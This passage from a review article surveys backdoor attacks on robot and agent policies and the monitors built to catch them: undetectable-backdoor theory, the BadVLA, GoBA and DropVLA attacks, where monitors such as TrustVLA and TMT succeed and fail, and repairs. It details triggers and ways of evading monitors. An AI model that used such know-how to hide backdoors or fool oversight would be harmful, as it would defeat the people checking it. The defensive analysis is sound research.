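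Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a much stronger limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their first construction, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature, the technique computers use to verify that a software update comes from its maker. If tiny changes to the input encode a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. If the signature scheme is secure, only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a defender who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from the original.

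A backdoor triggered by a valid signature has practically no fuzzy triggers. A signature with one wrong digit fails just as a random one does, so a search can't use near misses to get closer to the trigger.

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who can read all the weights. It applies to a simpler kind of model that relies on random features. The attacker trains the model on honest data with the usual algorithm but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

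Both attackers are far stronger than someone who contributes poisoned recordings, because they build the model themselves, or at least pick its random numbers, and can put a precise rule into it. A data contributor can only teach the rule through examples, and somebody else sets up and trains the network. Ordinary training is very unlikely to turn a few hundred poisoned examples into a signature check. It tends to learn an approximate rule, which misfires. The theorems therefore do not show that backdoors from poisoned data are undetectable. They do mean that a company cannot rely on any test to prove that a finished policy downloaded from a stranger is clean. A company that trains its own policy on a stranger's data avoids this particular danger.

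In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when a defence is possible. In their game, a trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker must change a model's answer on that input while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged. The defender then receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which. Because the attacker cannot choose the trigger, they must be able to insert a backdoor for almost any input.

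Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoor depends mainly on how flexible the class of models is. An inflexible model cannot change its output on one input without also changing it on many others, so its backdoor must misfire, which lets the defender detect it.

A defender with limited computing power can still defend against a backdoor if the class of models is efficiently learnable. The defender collects the suspect model's outputs on random inputs, trains a new model on them, and compares the two models on the input being checked. The random inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so if the checked input does, the new model will produce the original output instead of the attacker's. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size, provided that a strong form of code scrambling called indistinguishability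 obfuscation is possible.

The reassuring part of this theory guarantees little about large neural networks, because they are so flexible. The defender in the theory has an advantage over anyone searching for a trigger, because the defender already has the suspicious input. Someone who monitors a policy while it runs has the same advantage.

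## Can a backdoor be caught while the policy is running?

Monitors can catch many backdoors while the policy is running, especially on familiar tasks. In the broadest comparison on robot policies, the best monitor caught at least 95% of triggered episodes on familiar tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of benign ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it missed about a quarter of the triggered episodes in one attack and wrongly flagged nearly 9% of benign episodes in another. At that false-alarm rate, almost all alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

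### What a monitor can observe

A robot's operator can inspect its camera images and instructions, but simple defences that only read or alter these inputs have done badly. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor that makes the model OpenVLA carry out a whole movement of the attacker's choosing when a certain phrase and object appear together. The attack succeeded 75.4% of the time without a defence and 75.6% with random noise added to the images. Using a language model to check each instruction for triggers reduced the success rate to 54.7%. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction stopped the attack, but the robot then failed all its ordinary tasks. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that compressing the images or adding noise did nothing against two other backdoors.

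A monitor can also watch the policy's actions, or the probability the policy assigns to each possible action. If the defender runs the model on their own computer, the monitor can read its hidden layers and attention weights too. A customer who uses the model through a provider's interface usually can't see these.

The monitors discussed here learn what is normal from benign episodes, in which the trigger does not appear. The defender runs the policy, calculates a score at each decision and sets a threshold that benign scores rarely exceed. The defender can collect these episodes by running the poisoned policy itself, as long as nobody shows it the trigger during collection.

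As with misfires, a low false alarm rate per decision can become a high one over a whole episode. *TMT* (2026), which presents a monitor for vision-language-action models, therefore takes the highest score from each benign episode and sets one of its two thresholds at the 99th percentile of those maxima plus a margin.

The defender also needs enough benign episodes to keep false alarms rare. If the threshold is the highest score among n of them, the next benign episode has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, because each of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely to score highest. That is 17% for five episodes and 2.4% for 40. Fu and colleagues set their threshold slightly differently but measured almost the same false alarm rates in a test on saved readings: 17.2% with five clean samples, 10% with ten, 4.5% with 20 and 2.5% with 40.

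### Watching the actions

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, judge a reinforcement-learning agent by its action probabilities. At each step, the program compares the probability pₖ of each action k with its mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ in clean runs:

D = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Suppose a policy normally gives "fire" a probability of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the probability suddenly jumps to 90%, which is seven standard deviations higher, that action alone adds ½ × 7², or 24.5, to the score. A change of one standard deviation would add 0.5.

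Over a whole run, the program averages D and counts the steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It combines the two figures and flags the run if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs. It should therefore flag about 5% of clean runs.

On four Atari games, the monitor's AUC was above 0.90. In three competitive games where the opponent's movements are the trigger, it caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%, in a test with 1,000 episodes of each kind. The version used in the competitive games also measures how abruptly the scores change, and without that measure it caught only about half of the triggered episodes.

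Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoored policy drifts slightly even when the trigger is absent, which would let a defender detect the backdoor before any attack. But to see that drift, the defender needs clean runs from an unpoisoned policy, and a defender with an unpoisoned policy has little reason to use the suspect one. If the clean runs come from the suspect policy, they already contain the drift. The paper isn't clear about which policy supplied them.

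The score also does not account for the agent's observations. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian departs from its average behaviour, as a triggered car does. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may need recalibrating for new opponents or an updated policy, and they leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

Syeda and Elmahallawy offer some evidence on attacks that keep actions within the normal range. In two of their three attacks, one tag in the instruction activates the backdoor and another suppresses it. They compared these attacks with State Backdoor, whose trigger is the robot arm's starting position. Each cell in the table gives the result for cube sorting, then for the brick task.

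| Test | Flags an attack when | State Backdoor | Joint reading and image, no tags | Joint reading and tag | Joint reading, image and tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier test, share of triggered actions flagged | judged action by action | 98%, 96% | 11%, 76% | 1%, 9% | 3%, 18% |
| Action-distribution test, divergence | above 1 | 109.9, 61.4 | 4.6, 33.4 | 143.7, 109.1 | 143.5, 100 |
| Repetition test, attack success on the second try | above 30% | 80%, 79% | 0%, 54% | 73%, 66% | 67%, 67% |

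The outlier test was fitted to the first actions that the backdoored model predicted on 100 clean frames, then applied to the model's actions on triggered frames one at a time. It was set to flag about 10% of clean actions, so flagging 1% to 18% of triggered actions is close to chance.

The suppressing tag may have contributed little to this. On cube sorting, the attack without tags also had a detection rate of only 11%. State Backdoor may have been easier to catch mainly because its malicious actions were extreme. On a normalised scale, they were 13 to 19 units from the clean actions, compared with less than 1.5 for the two attacks with tags.

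The action-distribution test compared the model's actions on 100 frames with and without the trigger, and flagged all three new attacks. This is compatible with the outlier result because each malicious action can be unremarkable by itself, but if the robot makes nearly the same movement whatever it sees, its actions as a group look very different from normal ones.

A live monitor could not use this test unchanged, because the researchers had already sorted the inputs into clean and triggered. The monitor would have to compare the robot's recent actions with benign recordings, but a robot's actions also change when it moves from reaching to grasping. The repetition test, which fed the model each of 100 triggered inputs twice, likewise requires the defender to have the trigger and know the attacker's target.

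The distribution test was also less successful on a second model, OpenVLA. In simulated tasks, the divergence was only 0.04 to 0.12, too small to flag any of the attacks. (The paper's limitations section says both that the attacks evaded the test on these tasks and that the test caught the attacks on most of these tasks.) All these tests used separate recorded frames, so they don't show how many benign episodes would set off an alarm.

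### Looking inside the policy

Fu and colleagues look for signs of a trigger in the model's hidden layers. A vision-language-action model divides each camera image into small patches and represents each patch as a token. For every token and layer, TrustVLA calculates an uncertainty

u = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the model's vocabulary and E is the total evidence, computed from the scores that the model would give to each word at that point. In ordinary scenes, u varies from patch to patch. The two backdoors in the study made it nearly uniform across the image.

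Suppose two patches have evidence E = V and E = 4V, which gives uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.17. If the trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.02, so most of the difference between them disappears. TrustVLA adds this sign to two others (the way evidence builds up through the layers and unusual variation in the first layer) and raises an alarm when the total is too high.

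To find the cause, the program then identifies patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the model as a whole, groups them into small regions covering at most 6% of the image, and masks each region in turn. If masking a region returns the score to normal, the program treats that region as the trigger and fills it in from its surroundings. If no region passes this test, the robot should stop. Masking is useful because the objects a robot is handling also attract attention. In one comparison, the robot completed 74% of triggered tasks when the program relied on attention alone and 88% with the full method.

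The two test attacks were BadVLA, which makes a robot fail its task when it sees a visual trigger, and INFUSE, which is designed to survive later training on clean data. In simulation, TrustVLA caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered episodes for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 benign episodes for each attack, which puts the false alarm rate below about 0.15% on tasks like these.

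The team also placed harmless patches in the image to check how the monitor treats inputs that resemble the trigger. Neither a white patch in the corner nor a grey one in the centre set off an alarm, but each was tested in only 20 episodes, so the true false-alarm rate for each could still be as high as 14%.

An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train the policy to keep its internal readings normal when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues' monitor still caught all 50 triggered episodes in both cases when they tried two strengths of this countermeasure, but a determined attacker would probably try more strengths.

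TrustVLA works only if the trigger occupies a small part of the image. It therefore doesn't cover triggers in the instruction, which Li, Zhao and colleagues found more effective. Their backdoor had an average success rate of 66.7% with a phrase alone and 46.2% with an object alone.

### Telling a new task from an attack

Robots often receive new tasks, which change the images, the hidden layers and the movements even without an attack. *TMT* tests whether a monitor can distinguish these changes from those caused by an attack. Its own monitor makes two checks.

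The token check learns what the tokens entering the model look like in benign episodes. During training, the researchers mix the tokens X with random noise and teach a network f to predict the noise minus X. When the network later receives tokens without noise, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages out to zero. The score is the size of the error:

s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (number of values in X)

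The error is small for tokens like those in training and larger for others. The network also receives a summary of the previous observation.

The layer check uses a second network to predict how the tokens will change from one layer of the model to the next. A large prediction error suggests that the model is processing the input in an unusual way. The check watches only one pair of neighbouring layers. To choose the pair, the program waits for an episode on a familiar task that both checks flag as abnormal, then picks the layers with the most excessive error. TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks therefore depend on the backdoor having already fired once on a familiar task.

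The test used three attacks on a version of OpenVLA. BadVLA's trigger was a white patch. GoBA makes the robot pick up and carry a particular box whenever that box is in view, instead of the objects named in the instruction. DropVLA opens the gripper when the instruction contains a certain ordinary word and the image contains a red dot.

The researchers trained the monitors on benign episodes of three tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and tested them on tasks from the other seven. The percentages imply 350 triggered and 350 benign episodes each for BadVLA and GoBA, and 250 of each kind for DropVLA. The table includes ReDiffuser and FIPER, which the team adapted from other robotics work, and STRIP, an older detector for classifiers, which checks how outputs change when the input is perturbed.

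| Monitor | BadVLA caught | BadVLA false alarms | GoBA caught | GoBA false alarms | DropVLA caught | DropVLA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% | 0.57% | 83.4% | 8.57% | 73.6% | 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 18.0% | 50.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% | 4.0% | 15.1% | 0.3% | 22.8% | 0% |
| FIPER | 0% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 26.0% | 0% |
| STRIP | 22.6% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

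TrustVLA matched TMT on BadVLA, but on GoBA it flagged benign episodes almost three times as often as triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks only partly explain this. Even when the researchers gave TrustVLA benign episodes from all the tasks, it caught only 18.6% of triggered GoBA episodes and flagged 22.2% of benign ones. TMT's developers ran this comparison and describe it as post hoc, so a neutral test might show a smaller gap.

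TMT misses some triggered episodes because its threshold is too high. Its AUC on DropVLA was 1.000, so triggered episodes practically always scored higher than benign ones, and a lower threshold could have caught nearly all of them with hardly any false alarms. The problem is worse for STRIP, which had a detection rate of only 4% on GoBA despite an AUC of 0.94. A threshold that works for three tasks may not work for seven others, and the defender can't correct it without benign episodes of those tasks.

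The token check alone caught 95.4% of GoBA episodes on familiar tasks but only 0.57% on unfamiliar ones. The layer check fell only from 88.8% to 83.4%. Nearly all of TMT's success against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks therefore depends on the layer check, which needs an earlier incident.

An alarm can also come too late. The monitor flagged BadVLA at the first triggered decision, but it flagged DropVLA an average of 5.7 decisions later, when the robot may already have dropped what it was holding. That average counts only the episodes that the monitor caught.

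### Why purposeful attacks are harder to spot

A robot under the BadVLA attack moves away from the objects it should be handling, a movement unlike anything in the benign recordings. A robot under the GoBA attack approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away, just as it does in ordinary work, except that it chooses the wrong object.

A monitor that looks for strange behaviour has few signs to detect here, and a new task makes detection harder because the benign behaviour is also unfamiliar. *TMT* reports that RND, a simple monitor, had an AUC of 0.189 on GoBA, meaning that it usually scored a benign episode of a new task as more suspicious than an attack.

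Attacks that make a robot carry out a chosen sequence of movements are also harder to build than attacks that only make it fail. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that BadVLA stopped the robot from completing its task nearly every time, while their own attack produced the intended sequence in an average of 58.4% of simulated trials. On a real arm, their attack succeeded half the time, and the robot completed its ordinary tasks only 60% of the time.

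A monitor could instead check whether the action fits the instruction. *IDEA* (2026) does this for language-model agents that operate graphical interfaces. In clean behaviour, the instruction determines the action, and the evidence for that action lies in the part of the screen the instruction refers to. A trigger breaks at least one of these links. The monitor scores both links at every step by comparing them with clean steps. It detected every type of attack in the study, but the researchers chose the final form of the score after seeing five of them, and they tested those five on a single model with 3 billion parameters. The same approach might work against GoBA, since the robot's instruction does not ask for the box.

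The only real-robot test of *TMT* used GoBA. In a demonstration, the arm was instructed to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife instead when an aubergine was in view. The researchers trained the monitor on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 episodes per task. It caught every triggered episode and had no false alarms. The percentages for the other monitors imply 60 benign episodes, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

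RND did as well as TMT on the real robot, although it used only the robot's own state and had caught just 0.57% of GoBA episodes in simulation. The test shows that TMT can work on hardware, but it doesn't show that the more elaborate method is needed, because the malicious movement must have been easy to distinguish from the benign ones in those two tasks.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose an attacker shows the trigger in one episode out of 1,000, and the monitor performs as TMT did against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks. In 1,000 episodes, it would on average catch

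1 × 0.834 ≈ 0.83 attacks

and raise

999 × 0.0857 ≈ 86 false alarms.

About 1% of alarms are real (0.83 / (0.83 + 86)). Staff would investigate roughly 100 false alarms for every attack they found, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before they found one.

With the BadVLA figures, about 15% of alarms would be real. For DropVLA, the monitor raised no false alarms in 250 episodes, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, in which case only 6% of alarms would be real.

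The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, without any loss of detection, for half of the GoBA alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take around 3,600 benign episodes with no false alarms, about ten times as many as the comparison used.

If the backdoor also misfires on look-alikes in another 1% of episodes, and the monitor catches misfires as often as deliberate activations, about 10% of alarms would be real.

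### Repairing the input or the policy

False alarms matter less if the response to them is harmless. Stopping a robot delays its work and can be dangerous, so several teams have tried to let it continue safely after an alarm.

After five suspicious steps in a row, Yu and colleagues' program replaces about half of the agent's actions with the one that was most common at the same point in clean runs. In the game Breakout, this raised the average score with the trigger from 33 to 518. The undefended agent scored only 445 without the trigger, so the repair seems to have improved its play. This is surprising, because the method chooses replacement actions only by how far the run has progressed. It may work because the games unfold in much the same way each time, which a robot in a busy kitchen could hardly rely on.

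Another option is to remove the trigger from the image. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Bera. It measures each image token's Mahalanobis distance from tokens in successful clean episodes, and flags those that are both unusual and the focus of attention in the deeper layers. It then hides the matching parts of the image, and a separate network redraws them from what remains. The policy receives the redrawn image and needs no retraining.

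Li, Fu and colleagues tested Bera on two models and four tasks, with 30 trials per task. It reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%, and task success without the trigger fell by at most one trial in 30. With Bera on DexGraspVLA, one of the two models, the robot did what its owner wanted in an average of 74% of triggered trials and what the attacker wanted in about 8%. In the remaining 18% or so, it did neither. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which the researchers attribute to the cap fitting naturally into the scene.

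TrustVLA also repairs the image, but only after an alarm. On a real arm, a purple block reduced success to one trial in 30 on each of two tasks. With the repair, the arm succeeded in 15 and 24 trials, compared with 17 and 28 when the block was absent. When Fu and colleagues told the program exactly where the trigger was in the BadVLA simulations, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, so much of the remaining loss came from failing to find the right region.

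*TMT* repairs the policy itself through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The researchers freeze a copy of the backdoored policy as the teacher and run two versions of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the clean version, and its actions control both. This produces pairs of observations that differ in little except the trigger. The policy π′ then learns to take the teacher's clean action in both cases, by minimising

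‖π′(o) − π(o)‖² + ‖π′(õ) − π(o)‖²

where π is the teacher, o is the clean observation and õ is the triggered one. No unpoisoned policy is necessary, because the backdoored one already behaves well when the trigger is absent.

The table shows how often the robot completed its proper task on LIBERO-10 before and after each repair.

| Repair | Attack | With the trigger, before | With the trigger, after | Without the trigger, before | Without the trigger, after |
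|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA, image repair | BadVLA | 0% | 84.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| TrustVLA, image repair | INFUSE | 0% | 86.6% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| TMT, self-distillation | BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| TMT, self-distillation | GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| TMT, self-distillation | DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

Self-distillation restored nearly all of the lost performance, but the defender must already have the trigger to create the pairs. The method also doesn't directly train the policy to unlearn a second backdoor with a different trigger. The researchers call the results preliminary.

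Matching pairs, recordings of the same moment with and without the trigger, are hard to obtain outside a simulator. After an alarm, the defender has only the recording with the trigger. Erasing the suspicious region, as TrustVLA and Bera do, might approximate the missing recording. The published experiments used only exact pairs from simulation, so it is unknown how well the repair would work with edited images.
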